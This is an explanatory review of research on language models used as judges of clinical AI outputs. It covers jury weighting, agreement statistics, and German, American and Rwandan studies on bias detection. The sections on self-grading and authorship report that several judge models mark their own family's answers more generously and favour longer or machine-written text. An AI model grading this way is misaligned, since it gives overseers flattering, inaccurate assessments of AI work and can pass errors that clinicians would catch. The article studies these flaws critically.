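This choice can decide whether a jury detects bias. Suppose clinicians score 100 answers on avoiding bias, giving 98 a 5 and two a 1. Juror A gives every answer a 5. Juror B correctly gives the two biased answers a 1 but gives ten sound answers a 4. If B has weight w and A has 1 − w, the jury's score is off by 4(1 − w) on each biased answer and by w on each of the ten sound answers that B marked down.

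- The absolute differences add up to 8(1 − w) + 10w, or 8 + 2w, which is smallest when w is 0. The program ignores B, and both biased answers score 5.
- The squared differences add up to 32(1 − w)² + 10w², which is smallest when w is about 0.76. The biased answers then score just under 2.

The absolute rule discards the only juror that detected the bias, because its ten small false alarms outweigh the other jurors' two large misses. With equal weights, the biased answers would score 3. Weights fitted by either rule also depend on the labelled texts used to fit them, so the hospital needs a second labelled set to check that the weights work on new outputs.

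Juries can work well on narrow factual questions. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, ten judges voted on whether AI-written summaries contained particular facts. The researchers compared the votes with the majority view of seven physicians, using kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance. On one system's summaries, the jury scored 0.81, higher than each of its members and compared with 0.67 for a single physician. But Pakull and colleagues found no measurable gain from the jury in their German audit. When most jurors are weak, a jury can also be less accurate than its best member. If GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 voted on the RaceBias answers and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 81% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o alone.

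### Errors that every juror shares

Averaging works by cancelling errors that point in different directions. If every juror gives a biased answer a 5, the jury's score is 5 under any set of weights that adds up to 1. The same limit applies in milder form when errors merely tend to coincide. Suppose each juror's error has variance σ² and any two jurors' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error for m jurors is then

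σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m).

If jurors' errors are independent (ρ = 0), using three jurors cuts the variance to a third of a single juror's. If their errors are correlated at 0.6, three jurors cut it only to 73% and ten to 64%, and no number of jurors can bring it below 60%.

Judges from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Rouillard and colleagues found this with a jury of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. They counted a severe error when an expert panel had rated a diagnosis as dangerous for the patient and a judge scored its safety at least three points higher. The severe error rate was 5.3% for Claude, 7.4% for Gemini and 3.2% for o3. The jury's rate was 4.2%, higher than o3's alone. At least one model made a severe error in eight cases, and a majority did in five of those. The rates imply about 95 dangerous diagnoses, so if the models had erred independently, a majority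 would be expected to err in fewer than one case.

One of the eight cases shows how such an error can arise. The expert panel rated a stroke diagnosis as dangerous partly because doctors manage strokes differently in younger patients. The panel knew the patient's age, but the researchers hadn't given it to any of the jurors, so adding a fourth model with the same information would not have helped.

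Even so, the jury may have been safer than a second group of physicians, who had a severe error rate of 16.7%. That figure comes from at most two errors, because the group rescored only 30 diagnoses.

Calibration can correct one kind of shared error. All three models were stricter than the expert panel but ranked the diagnoses in roughly the same order as the panel did. Rouillard and colleagues therefore used isotonic regression, which converts each jury score to a typical human score without reversing the order of any two texts. After this correction, the jury did at least as well as the second group of physicians on every measure. Calibration can't separate texts that the jury scored the same, so if fair and insulting answers both get a 5 for avoiding bias, their scores will still be equal afterward.

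## Checking the judge's scores against clinicians

Researchers need clinicians' scores to fit a jury's weights and calibrate its scores, and a hospital needs them to test its judge. In the test, clinicians score a set of outputs without seeing the judge's scores. Researchers combine the clinicians' scores for each output into one reference label, usually the majority verdict or the median, then calculate how closely the judge's scores for the same outputs match the labels.

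### Three measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of outputs to which the judge and the clinicians give the same score. It is easy to understand, but it includes matches that happen by chance. Two raters who each pass 80% of outputs at random will agree on about 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

Cohen's kappa takes out the luck. If p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected from how often each rater uses each score, then

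κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. In its ordinary form, kappa gives a small disagreement on a five-point scale the same weight as a large one.

The intraclass correlation, which separates differences between texts from disagreement between raters, suits numerical scores. Because it uses squared differences, large disagreements lower it far more than small ones.

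In this invented example, a clinician and two judges score four record summaries from 1 to 5.

| | Summary 1 | Summary 2 | Summary 3 | Summary 4 | Agreement | Kappa | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | | | |
| Judge A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0% | −0.23 | 0.77 |
| Judge B | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 75% | 0.67 | 0.13 |

Judge A scores every summary one point higher than the clinician does, so its scores never match but its ranking does. Judge B matches the clinician three times out of four, then gives a 4 to the summary the clinician rated worst. B has the higher kappa, but A has the higher intraclass correlation. A hospital worried about dangerous summaries should prefer A, because subtracting a point from every score corrects it completely, whereas the hospital can't tell from B's scores which of its two 4s is wrong.

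The intraclass correlation comes in several versions. The one in the table counts a constant difference between raters as disagreement, while a version that measures only consistency would give judge A a perfect 1. Researchers can also report the reliability of a single rater or of several raters' average, which is usually higher. An intraclass correlation is therefore hard to interpret unless its version is stated.

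### Clinician–clinician agreement as the yardstick

Reference labels are opinions, and clinicians' opinions differ even on narrow questions. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) took fill-in-the-gap questions from German medical students' flashcards and had five language models supply the missing terms. Ten physicians marked the answers to 200 of these questions as correct or incorrect, using a reference answer. On average, pairs of physicians agreed on 84% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.612. It would be unreasonable to reject a judge for failing to reach a kappa of 0.9 on this task.

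A majority of ten physicians is steadier than any one of them, so a judge will usually agree better with the majority than with an individual. To make the comparison between judge and clinician fair, Philipp and colleagues held out each physician in turn and compared that physician with the majority of the other nine. This raised the physicians' average kappa from 0.612 to 0.709. The best judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.694 against the majority of all ten. That is well above the first physician average but close to the second, so the judge did about as well as a physician, though its 95% confidence interval (0.619 to 0.754) means it could be somewhat worse or somewhat better.

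The rule for combining clinicians' opinions can matter even more. Li and colleagues, who reviewed 134 healthcare studies, cite a judge whose verdicts agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

### Favourable results

One of the most widely cited favourable results comes from the University of Wisconsin. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford and colleagues describe a judge that applies the PDSQI-9, a nine-item scorecard for AI-written summaries of several clinical notes. They compared judges built with simple instructions, worked examples, two kinds of further training and teams of cooperating models. Their main measure was the intraclass correlation, which researchers had also used to validate the scorecard with human raters.

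Genovese and colleagues report that the judge based on OpenAI's o3-mini reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the clinicians (95% confidence interval 0.772 to 0.854). The median difference between its scores and the experts' was zero. Worked examples made GPT-4o a worse judge. Models that reasoned step by step or had extra training in following instructions outperformed the juries.

This is strong evidence that the judge gives summaries roughly the scores clinicians would. But a single figure for all the ratings can hide an item on the scorecard where the judge and clinicians disagree, and the median difference can be zero even if a minority of the judge's scores are far off.

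Judges have also done well at fact-checking. Genovese and colleagues describe VeriFact, a system that searches a patient's record for evidence and uses a judge to decide whether that evidence supports each statement in an account of the hospital stay. Three clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements from 100 patients' accounts. VeriFact matched their labels on 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of individual claims, while the clinicians agreed with one another on 66.6% to 88.5% of statements, depending on the type. VeriFact often marked statements in physicians' own accounts as unsupported because the physicians knew things that were not in the record.

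The perioperative judge, which deals with care before, during and after surgery, had a more realistic test. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) studied an AI assistant that answers surgical patients' questions at two Mayo Clinic sites. They collected 1,285 exchanges with 112 patients. Two physicians independently labelled whether each question was within the assistant's remit and whether the assistant responded properly. They settled disagreements by discussion, with a third physician's help if necessary.

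| Physicians' label | Exchanges | Same label from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Within remit, good answer | 884 | 832 (94%) |
| Within remit, faulty or missing answer | 324 | 294 (91%) |
| Outside remit, properly declined or redirected | 44 | 42 (95%) |
| Outside remit, wrongly answered | 33 | 28 (85%) |

The judge agreed with the physicians' label in 1,196 exchanges, or 93.1%. If it had assigned its labels at random in the same proportions, it would have agreed in about 53.1% of exchanges. Kappa is therefore (0.9307 − 0.5309) / (1 − 0.5309), or 0.852.

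The study's design makes this result convincing. The judge followed the same sequence of decisions as the physicians and could check the answers against approved clinical guidance. The team refined the judge's instructions using 132 questions that physicians had made up, then used the same instructions for the real patients. The physicians considered 357 of the assistant's responses wrong, so the judge had many errors to find. It caught 322 of them, a sensitivity of 90.2%, and wrongly flagged 50 sound responses. Half of those 50 were relevant but did not address exactly what the patient had asked.

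The judge estimated the assistant's overall accuracy at 71.1%, close to the physicians' 72.2%, partly because its 50 false alarms nearly cancelled out its 35 missed faults. A hospital could safely use such a judge to track the assistant's average performance but could still send out a wrong answer that the judge had passed.

The assistant and its judge both ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may have had the same gaps in knowledge. Physicians supplied the reference labels, so any mistakes the judge overlooked for this reason would count among the 35 misses unless the physicians overlooked them too. Collaco and colleagues treated the exchanges as independent even though each patient contributed about 11 on average, so the confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

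### The German hospital audit

Pakull and colleagues tested judges more broadly in their November 2026 audit. Six open-weight models graded four datasets that clinicians had already rated. The judges were two versions of Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model, a smaller Qwen3, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Google's MedGemma and Mistral's Magistral Small.

The table gives agreement as Gwet's coefficient, which corrects for chance and is less affected than kappa when one score dominates. The ranges for the judges cover all the models and instructions tested.

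| Texts | Format | Agreement among experts | Judges with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports | Pointwise | 0.96 | 0.62 to 0.87 |
| 97 summaries of nursing records | Pointwise | 0.80 | 0.69 to 0.86 |
| 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one human-written and one model-written | Pairwise | 0.78 | 0.20 to 0.50 |
| 710 sections of letters to cancer patients | Pass-or-fail | 0.89 | 0.52 to 0.88 |

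The judges did worst at choosing between discharge summaries. Their agreement with the experts on which summary was more complete ranged from −0.06 to 0.39, compared with 0.51 among the experts themselves.

A hospital that chooses a judge by its agreement score could reject the one that misses the fewest serious errors. In the patient letters, the judge that caught the largest share of serious errors (90%) had the lowest agreement with the oncologists (0.52) because it raised so many false alarms.

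#### Replacing the experts

Pakull and colleagues then asked what would change if a judge's verdicts replaced the experts'. For each format they chose a judge and instructions that had matched the experts well on the same data, so the comparison favoured the judge.

In the pointwise format, the score category changed in 57.2% of cases (95% confidence interval 48.5% to 64.8%). Most changes went in a consistent direction. The judge overrated the conciseness of the report summaries by 1.31 points on average and their accuracy by 0.66. It underrated the thoroughness of the nursing summaries by 1.05 points. Overrating accuracy is the most worrying of these errors because it could lead a hospital to trust a model that makes mistakes.

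A hospital could correct a consistent error by calibration, but only for the type of text it had tested. The same judge overrated the usefulness of report summaries by 0.54 points and underrated that of nursing summaries by 0.21. A correction learned from the reports would have made the nursing scores less accurate.

The 57.2% figure has no human comparison. Some categories would have changed if one new clinician had replaced the panel, but the audit doesn't show how many. The human benchmark for average error was 0.53 points on the report summaries and 0.82 on the nursing summaries. Every judge did worse than the benchmark on the reports, but most were close to it on the nursing summaries.

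In the pairwise format, the winner changed in 41.7% of comparisons. The confidence interval is wide, from 26.9% to 58.4%, because there were only 35 pairs of summaries. The winner changed most often on clinical utility, at 54.3%, which is probably what a hospital choosing between two systems cares about most.

In the pass-or-fail format, the judge missed about 10% of the errors that either oncologist considered major or critical (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). If a hospital's letters contained 200 such errors a month, the judge would miss about 20, and possibly as many as 36.

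#### Text order and AI authorship

The judges received each pair of discharge summaries in both orders. MedGemma agreed with the experts 54% of the time when the human-written summary came first and 30% when it came second. The same change lowered Magistral's accuracy from 52% to 33%, but gpt-oss-120b's only from 50% to 48%.

Pakull and colleagues base their finding that judges prefer AI-written text partly on these reversals. For MedGemma, 32% of choices moved towards the model's summary and 2% towards the human-written one. But a judge that favoured whichever summary came first would produce the same pattern when the human-written summary moved to second place.

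The overall choices are better evidence, because showing each pair in both orders balances out the effect of position. The experts preferred the human-written summary 84.6% of the time and the model's 7.4%, and called the rest ties. The judge chosen for the replacement test, gpt-oss-120b, preferred the human-written summary 66.3% of the time and the model's 33.7%, and never declared a tie. Random mistakes would also push a judge's choices towards an even split, so this comparison doesn't prove that the judge is biased towards machine-written prose. Whatever the cause, a hospital relying on this judge would have thought the AI system's summaries were much closer to its clinicians' than the experts did.

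#### Instructions that help one format and hurt another

The audit tested four set-ups. In the baseline, the judges received the criteria as the clinicians had seen them. Another set-up added the detailed rules from the clinicians' training, and another added worked examples. The fourth used a jury of three models with the baseline instructions. The table shows how the rules and examples changed the results, with figures in percentage points.

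| Added to the baseline | Pointwise scores | Pairwise choices | Serious errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Worse for all six judges | Up 9.6 for Magistral; down 2.9 to 7.0 for three others | Up 7.5 to 10.2 for four judges; down 9.8 for MedGemma |
| Worked examples | Better for three judges; slightly worse for one | Better for all six, by up to 14.2 | Up 16.7 for one judge; down 14.8 for another |

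Neither the rules nor the worked examples improved any judge's results on all three formats. The larger non-reasoning Qwen3 lost 14.8 points with worked examples but was the best judge at catching errors when it had the rules instead. Pakull and colleagues suggest that rules override the meaning a model has already learned for words such as "accurate", while examples refine it. They did not test this explanation, and it doesn't explain why four judges caught some errors only with the rules.

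Giving a judge the same input again could also change its verdict. Across three runs on the patient letters, the judges disagreed with themselves at average rates of 6.5% to 10.3%. The larger non-reasoning Qwen3 was the least consistent on this task, although it was among the most consistent in the other two formats. A hospital that tests its judge's consistency on scores from 1 to 5 therefore has to test it again for error detection.

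Pakull and colleagues also report that the judges diverged most from the experts on texts where the experts were unanimous. Clinicians would be especially likely to trust a judge on such clear cases. But this finding uses a measure that compares the whole spread of scores, so it is strictest when every expert gives the same score. When they measured the error in points instead, it was slightly smaller on texts where the experts agreed more.

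### Judges that almost never abstain

Philipp and colleagues told their ten physicians and nine judges to abstain if they lacked the medical knowledge to grade an answer with confidence. A clinician who abstains can pass the answer to a colleague.

The physicians' median abstention rate rose with difficulty, from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. Seven of the nine judges abstained on at most 0.51% of the full set of 19,000 answers, and the two that agreed best with the physicians, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, never abstained. The remaining two judges, both small models, abstained more often, at 4.2% and 6.4%, but their rates did not rise steadily with difficulty, and they were the least accurate in the study.

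Gemini 3 Flash gave a definite verdict on every answer in the core set, although it disagreed with the physicians' majority on about 12% of them. A large model may have less reason to abstain than a neurologist asked about skin disease, but a hospital that sent clinicians only the judge's uncertain cases would have sent none of these disagreements. More frequent abstention would help only if the judge abstained on the answers it was likely to get wrong, and the study did not test whether better instructions could achieve that.

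### Models that grade their own answers

The same study is one of the larger tests of whether judges favour their own work. For the five judges that had also written answers, Philipp and colleagues compared each one's marks for its own answers with those from judges in other model families. Four of the five marked their own answers correct more often than those judges did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, marked its own answers correct 4.4 points less often. Marking was also more generous in five of six comparisons between related models.

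This comparison holds the answers constant but doesn't control for the judge's general leniency, so a judge that scores every model generously will also score its own answers generously. A judge may also accept its own mistakes without favouring itself. If a model has wrongly learned that a drug treats a disease, it will give that answer in the exam and accept it when marking. The effect on a hospital's comparison of models is the same either way, because the judge passes mistakes that a physician would catch. Rouillard and colleagues found no such favouritism in their South African study, so it is not universal.

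*Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues, 2025) offers weaker evidence. The researchers compared GPT-4o with two medical models from their own company, John Snow Labs. Physicians who did not know which model had written each text preferred the company's smaller model on several tasks. For the factual accuracy of clinical summaries, they chose it 47% of the time and GPT-4o 25% of the time. The researchers then asked GPT-4o to rank the same outputs, including its own, and its ratings differed markedly from the physicians'.

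Kocaman and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o recognised and favoured its own writing, but they did not test this, for example by having an unrelated model rank the outputs. They also report that GPT-4o, as a judge, preferred the company's smaller model, which is hard to reconcile with strong favouritism towards itself. The physicians' ratings were also an unreliable standard for checking the judge. When the physicians compared the smaller model with GPT-4o on factual accuracy, the intraclass correlation was 0.14 for a single physician and 0.33 for the average of three, even in the version that ignores constant differences between raters. Because the physicians agreed so little, a judge could differ from them without being wrong.

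### Why the studies disagree

Part of the difference comes from the task. Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 49 studies and found agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured work on clinical documents, 0.64 to 0.79 for less structured assessments, and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. These ranges mix different statistics, so only the broad pattern is reliable. HealthBench and MedHELM are near the lower end, but their clinicians also agreed poorly with each other.

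Agreement can vary just as much within one task. Genovese and colleagues describe a judge that checked clinical notes for contradictions. Its kappa with human reviewers was 1.00 for contradictions about the patient's gender, 0.79 for age and 0.32 for body parts. Contradictions about gender take only a few forms, but deciding whether two anatomical descriptions conflict requires medical knowledge.

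The rubric matters for a similar reason. In another study that Genovese and colleagues describe, five judges graded 1,080 answers to patients' questions. They averaged 98% accuracy in grading whether an answer matched the scientific consensus, but 68% in grading whether something was missing and 49% in grading empathy. To notice an omission, a judge has to work out what a good answer would have contained. The perioperative judge's task was easier because the physicians had already defined a good answer and supplied the guidance behind it.

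Language may also play a part. Most evidence in favour of judges comes from English texts, and Pakull and colleagues cite earlier research that found judges less consistent in other languages. But Philipp and colleagues' best judge came close to the physicians in German, on answers of only a term or short phrase. Neither German study ran its judges on English versions of the same texts, so they can't separate the effect of language from that of longer texts, harder criteria or different models.

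The choice of measure explains part of the apparent conflict between the German and Wisconsin results. The German judges' agreement on report summaries ranged from 0.62 to 0.87, which includes the Wisconsin judge's 0.818, yet replacing the German experts changed more than half of the score categories. This is possible because the German coefficient squares the differences between scores. On a five-point scale, a one-point miss counts for only a sixteenth as much as the largest possible miss. A judge can therefore change most of the scores by one point and still have high agreement, as judge A did in the invented example. The Wisconsin judge might also look worse if someone counted its changed categories.

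Published figures for agreement between judges and experts are typically encouraging. Li and colleagues found a median percentage agreement of 83% across 13 studies, a median kappa of 0.78 across 10, and a median correlation with expert scores of 0.69 across 13. But each median covers less than a tenth of the 134 studies in their review, and researchers whose judges did badly may have been less likely to publish. Kappa can also fall sharply when the texts change. When Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts, its kappa was 0.78 for the original versions and 0.24 after researchers altered them.

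Many studies did little to check their judges. Of the 49 that Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed, 13 involved no human experts, and the other 36 involved a median of three. Thirty-six of the 49 did no bias testing. Three tested for the effect of text order, two for favouritism towards a model's own output and one for the effect of length. None tested whether a judge's performance stayed the same over time.

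Of these studies, only MedHELM assessed demographic fairness. A judge's agreement with clinicians varies so much between criteria that good results on other criteria can't show whether it assesses fairness well. The judge may also share gaps in knowledge with the model it grades, and so miss that model's errors. This is a particular risk because, as Li, Akhtar and colleagues point out, training data leans towards English-language records from Western academic hospitals. Reference labels can expose these errors only if the clinicians who write them recognise what the models have missed. For an answer to a Rwandan health worker, that may require a clinician who knows Rwanda.

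## The Rwandan study in which clinicians saw demographic bias and judges did not

In a study by Williams and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in July 2026, six Rwandan doctors marked answers down on demographic bias, while five LLM judges gave almost every answer full marks. The researchers conclude that language models cannot recognise biased text. The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears, because a doctor could have marked an answer down without thinking it biased.

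### The questions and answers

The questions, answers and doctors' scores come from the earlier benchmark by Rutunda and colleagues. Over three weeks, community health workers in four districts used a phone app to record and send in 7,143 questions in Kinyarwanda. Six nurses rejected 1,534 that lacked essential details, didn't follow the required format or had unusable sound. Malaria (1,133 questions) and maternal and newborn health (802) were the largest named topics. Only 72 questions concerned gender-based violence.

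Fourteen general practitioners and six senior nurses then answered 5,422 of the questions as if staffing a telephone advice service. Five language models answered the same questions: Gemini-2-Flash, GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Meditron-70B, an open medical model.

Rutunda and colleagues published one question with two of its answers. A health worker asked what else to do for a 52-year-old woman who weighed 38 kilograms and had been speaking loudly during a commemoration of the 1994 genocide against the Tutsi. The health worker had already taken her somewhere quiet. The clinician replied briefly that she might have post-traumatic stress disorder, perhaps along with another mental disorder, and needed a psychiatrist. Gemini-2's much longer reply included breathing exercises, a warning not to ask about events in the genocide, and advice to find out whether she had enough to eat.

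### How the doctors and the judges scored them

Rutunda and colleagues randomly selected 524 questions for scoring, 416 in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda. Each had one human answer and the models' answers. Six general practitioners at Butaro District Hospital, with three to five years' experience, scored the answers. According to Williams and colleagues, the hospital and the Rwanda Biomedical Centre, which carries out health ministry programmes, chose these doctors to represent clinical judgement in frontline care.

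The doctors worked in two groups of three, and each group took half the questions. Two doctors in each group scored every answer independently. If their scores on any criterion differed by more than one point, they met to discuss it, with the third doctor leading. They couldn't agree on 18 questions, which the researchers removed. That left 506 questions and about 2,900 answers, not counting Meditron's answers in Kinyarwanda, which were unusable.

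The rubric is an adaptation of one that Google developed for its medical model Med-PaLM 2. Its eleven criteria are:

- agreement with medical consensus
- understanding of the question
- medical knowledge
- logical reasoning
- irrelevant content
- omission of important information
- severity of possible harm
- likelihood of harm
- clear communication
- understanding of the local context
- potential for demographic bias

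Rutunda and colleagues added or adapted the last two after consulting people in Rwanda. A high score is always good, so a 5 for irrelevant content means the answer has none.

The judges were GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Claude-4.1-Opus, MedGemma and GPT-OSS. All five received the same prompt with four worked examples. Williams and colleagues did not revise the prompt after seeing the results or train any judge for the task.

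### When a judge counts as matching the doctors

Williams and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the scores. For each judge and criterion, the model estimates the probability of each score from 1 to 5. Multiplying each score by its probability and adding the results gives the expected score, the average the judge would give over many answers. The model also estimates how uncertain that average is.

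A judge matches the doctors on a criterion if there is at least a 95% probability that its expected score is within 0.2 points of theirs. By the same 95% threshold, it is lenient if its expected score is more than 0.2 points higher than theirs and harsh if it is more than 0.2 points lower. Any other result is inconclusive.

Suppose the doctors' expected score is 4.3, so a judge's score has to lie between 4.1 and 4.5 to match. A judge whose score almost certainly lies between 4.3 and 4.5 matches the doctors. If the score could be anywhere from 4.2 to 4.6, the result is inconclusive. If it lies between 4.7 and 4.9, the judge is lenient.

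This rule compares averages, so it can't show whether a judge picks out the same bad answers as the doctors. If the doctors give two answers a 5 and a 3, and the judge gives them a 3 and a 5, both average 4. A judge that meets this fairly lenient standard may therefore still be of little use for finding individual faulty answers.

### Results by judge and by jury

Each of the five judges matched the doctors on fewer than half of the criteria. The table also gives each judge's overall odds ratio, which compares its odds of giving a higher score with the doctors' odds. If a doctor has a 50% chance of scoring an answer above a certain level, a judge with an odds ratio of 5.81 has an 85% chance of doing so, and a judge with an odds ratio of 0.33 has a 25% chance.

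| Judge | Criteria matched, out of 11 | Overall odds ratio | Other criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 4 | 0.88 | Some lenient, some harsh |
| MedGemma | 3 | Above 1 | Some lenient, some harsh |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 0.33 | Harsh on eight |
| Gemini | 1 | 5.81 | Lenient on eight |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | Above 1 | Some lenient, some harsh |

The paper's results section lists two criteria on which GPT-5 matched the doctors, as in the table, but its discussion lists only one. Claude came closest to the doctors overall, but its 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability) ran from 0.71 to 1.08. Williams and colleagues had decided in advance that a match required the whole interval to lie between 0.80 and 1.25, so Claude did not qualify either.

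The judges agreed with one another more than with the doctors. Weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily, averaged 0.53 between two judges, 0.32 between two doctors and 0.22 between a judge and a doctor. Repeated runs of the same judge agreed very closely, at 0.90. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement across a whole group, was slightly higher for the doctors (0.55) than for the judges (0.50), partly because Gemini's scores were so different from the other judges'. Discussion had also brought the doctors' scores closer together beforehand.

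Williams and colleagues combined the judges into three juries. The first weighted all five judges equally and matched the doctors on one criterion. The second used the weights that minimised the squared differences from the doctors' scores, and it matched on four. The third used the weights that minimised the absolute differences, and it matched on five, one more than Claude alone. Its weights were 0.45 for Claude, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.16 for MedGemma, and it left out the other two judges.

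Even that small gain may be overstated, because the researchers counted matches on the same eleven averages they had used to fit the weights and did not test the weights on a separate set of answers.

These results are much worse than those for HealthBench, where OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria it examined. Williams and colleagues suspect that the rubrics explain much of the difference. Deciding whether an answer gives the right dose, as a HealthBench criterion might require, is easier than rating its medical knowledge from 1 to 5. They also argue that MedHELM's broad completeness criterion would hide one of their findings, that judges are better at detecting missing information than irrelevant information.

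### Near-perfect marks for avoiding bias

The criterion for demographic bias measures how far an answer avoids bias based on factors "such as age, gender, race, ethnicity, or socioeconomic status". No judge's scores matched the doctors' on this criterion. According to the results section, virtually all the judges gave a perfect score to every answer. The stronger claim in the discussion section is that no judge identified any bias in any of the roughly 3,000 answers.

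General leniency can't explain why the judges missed the demographic bias. GPT-5 was harsher than the clinicians on eight of the other criteria, but it also found almost no bias. Combining the models into a jury could not help, because they all made the same error.

The judges did better on the criterion for local context, which covers whether an answer suits the region, the culture and the resources available in Rwanda. Their failure on bias was therefore probably not due simply to a lack of any information about the country. But the two criteria require different information. A judge can infer from general facts about rural health care that a village has no CT scanner, but to recognise that a phrase would insult a poor Rwandan woman, it needs some information about how people there talk about poverty.

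#### How much bias the doctors marked

The article doesn't report how many answers the doctors marked down for bias, or by how much, and its examples of such answers are in a supplementary table. But the published results allow a rough estimate.

A judge that gives every answer a 5 matches the doctors if their expected score is safely above 4.8. Since the judges gave almost every answer a 5 and still failed, the doctors' average was probably about 4.8 or lower. An average of 4.8 could mean that the doctors gave a fifth of the answers a 4 and the rest a 5, in which case they and the judges would disagree about subtle points of wording. It could also mean that the doctors gave one answer in twenty a 1 and the rest a 5, in which case the judges would have missed well over a hundred seriously biased answers.

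Rutunda and colleagues report that Gemini-2's answers outscored those of the general practitioners on every criterion, by between 0.38 and 1.10 points. The Rwandan doctors therefore rated their own colleagues' answers lower than Gemini-2's for avoiding bias. Since no score can exceed 5, the general practitioners' answers averaged at most 4.62 on this criterion.

The human answers probably don't explain the whole gap. They made up about a sixth of the English answers. If they averaged 1.10 points below a perfect score and every AI answer got a 5, the overall average would fall by only about 0.18, and the judges would have been within 0.2 points of the doctors. Some AI answers must have lost points too, unless the nurses' answers scored much worse than the general practitioners'.

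### Length, authorship and language

Williams and colleagues also tested the judges for scoring bias. They instructed the judges not to let length affect their scores, but three of the five favoured long answers far more than the doctors did. The table gives the odds ratios for a higher score when an answer is one standard deviation longer and when it comes from the evaluator's own family. "Family" means a related model for a judge and a human for a doctor.

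| Evaluator | Longer answer | Answer from own family |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.20 | 2.65 |
| MedGemma | 1.11 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5 | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| GPT-OSS | 1.98 | 1.05 |
| Claude | 2.57 | No Claude answers in the set |
| Gemini | 3.38 | 1.66 |

If an answer of average length has a 50% chance of a high score, the longer one has a 55% chance with the doctors, 72% with Claude and 77% with Gemini. Claude matched the doctors on more criteria than any other judge, but a hospital that chose it for that reason would also get scores that favor longer answers more than the doctors' scores do.

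Some preference for longer answers is reasonable, because they can contain more useful advice. Williams and colleagues suggest that the judges favour comprehensiveness. This would explain why every judge except GPT-5 was too lenient about irrelevant content, while the judges were not as lenient about missing information. A judge that favours comprehensiveness in this way would give an AI system an unfair advantage over clinicians, who write less. In the Kenyan study by Mwaniki and colleagues, the median answer was 100 words for clinicians and 1,015 for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

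The doctors' own preference looks much larger. Their odds ratio of 2.65 for human answers is the highest in the table, and Williams and colleagues call it the most severe bias of this kind. This seems to conflict with the benchmark, in which the same doctors scored the models' answers significantly higher than the clinicians' on every criterion. The most likely explanation is that the odds ratio is relative, and that the doctors rated human answers more generously than the AI judges did but still below the models' answers. Mwaniki and colleagues hid who wrote each answer in their Kenyan study, but the methods sections of the two Rwandan papers don't mention doing this. Even if authorship was hidden, a doctor could often have guessed it from the answer's length.

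Four of the five judges gave scores further from the doctors' when the answers were in Kinyarwanda. The average gap grew by 0.24 points for MedGemma, 0.12 for GPT-5, 0.10 for Gemini and 0.05 for Claude, though Gemini's credible interval includes zero. MedGemma and Gemini became more lenient, while GPT-5 and Claude became harsher. GPT-OSS's gap shrank by 0.13 points. Because the judges' scores shifted in different directions, averaging them into juries cancelled most of the effect, and the three juries' gaps changed by at most 0.06 points.

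Language may not be the only cause. The Kinyarwanda set had different questions, and only about a quarter as many as the English set. It also had no answers from Meditron, which had the lowest average score of the five models in English. The abstract of the preprint that Williams and colleagues posted in October 2025 called the decline in Kinyarwanda substantial. The published abstract says only that performance fell, which fits these figures better.

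### Whether 5 meant the same to doctors and judges

A score below 5 for avoiding bias doesn't necessarily mean that the doctor saw bias. PATH's *Designing Trust*, a guide to evaluating medical language models from a non-profit that helped run both Rwandan studies, has the same eleven criteria and describes every score on each. Two researchers who worked on the benchmark wrote this part of the guide. Its descriptions for demographic bias are, in shortened form:

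| Score | Meaning | Is the answer biased? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contains open or implied bias that could harm or disadvantage people | Yes |
| 2 | Shows some bias or stereotyping | Yes |
| 3 | Generally free from bias, but may neglect the needs of particular groups | No |
| 4 | Inclusive and unbiased, with small improvements possible | No |
| 5 | Free from bias, explicitly inclusive, and attentive to the needs of particular groups | No |

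On this scale an answer has to do something positive to earn a 5. The clinician's reply about the woman at the commemoration contains no stereotype, but it doesn't address whether she can afford food, so a doctor could fairly give it a 3. Gemini-2's reply raises the question of food and might get a 5. Short answers would generally score lower than long ones, which could explain why the general practitioners' answers lost more points than Gemini-2's.

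The two papers' main texts give only the question for each criterion, so the doctors and judges may not have worked from these descriptions. If they did, the judges were wrong to give nearly everything a 5, because few answers to a routine malaria question are explicitly inclusive. That would be a failure to follow the scale's wording, which is less alarming than missing an insult. If they had only the question, the doctors and judges may have used a 4 to mean different things. Either way, the average scores don't distinguish answers that stereotyped a patient from answers that merely didn't mention her circumstances.

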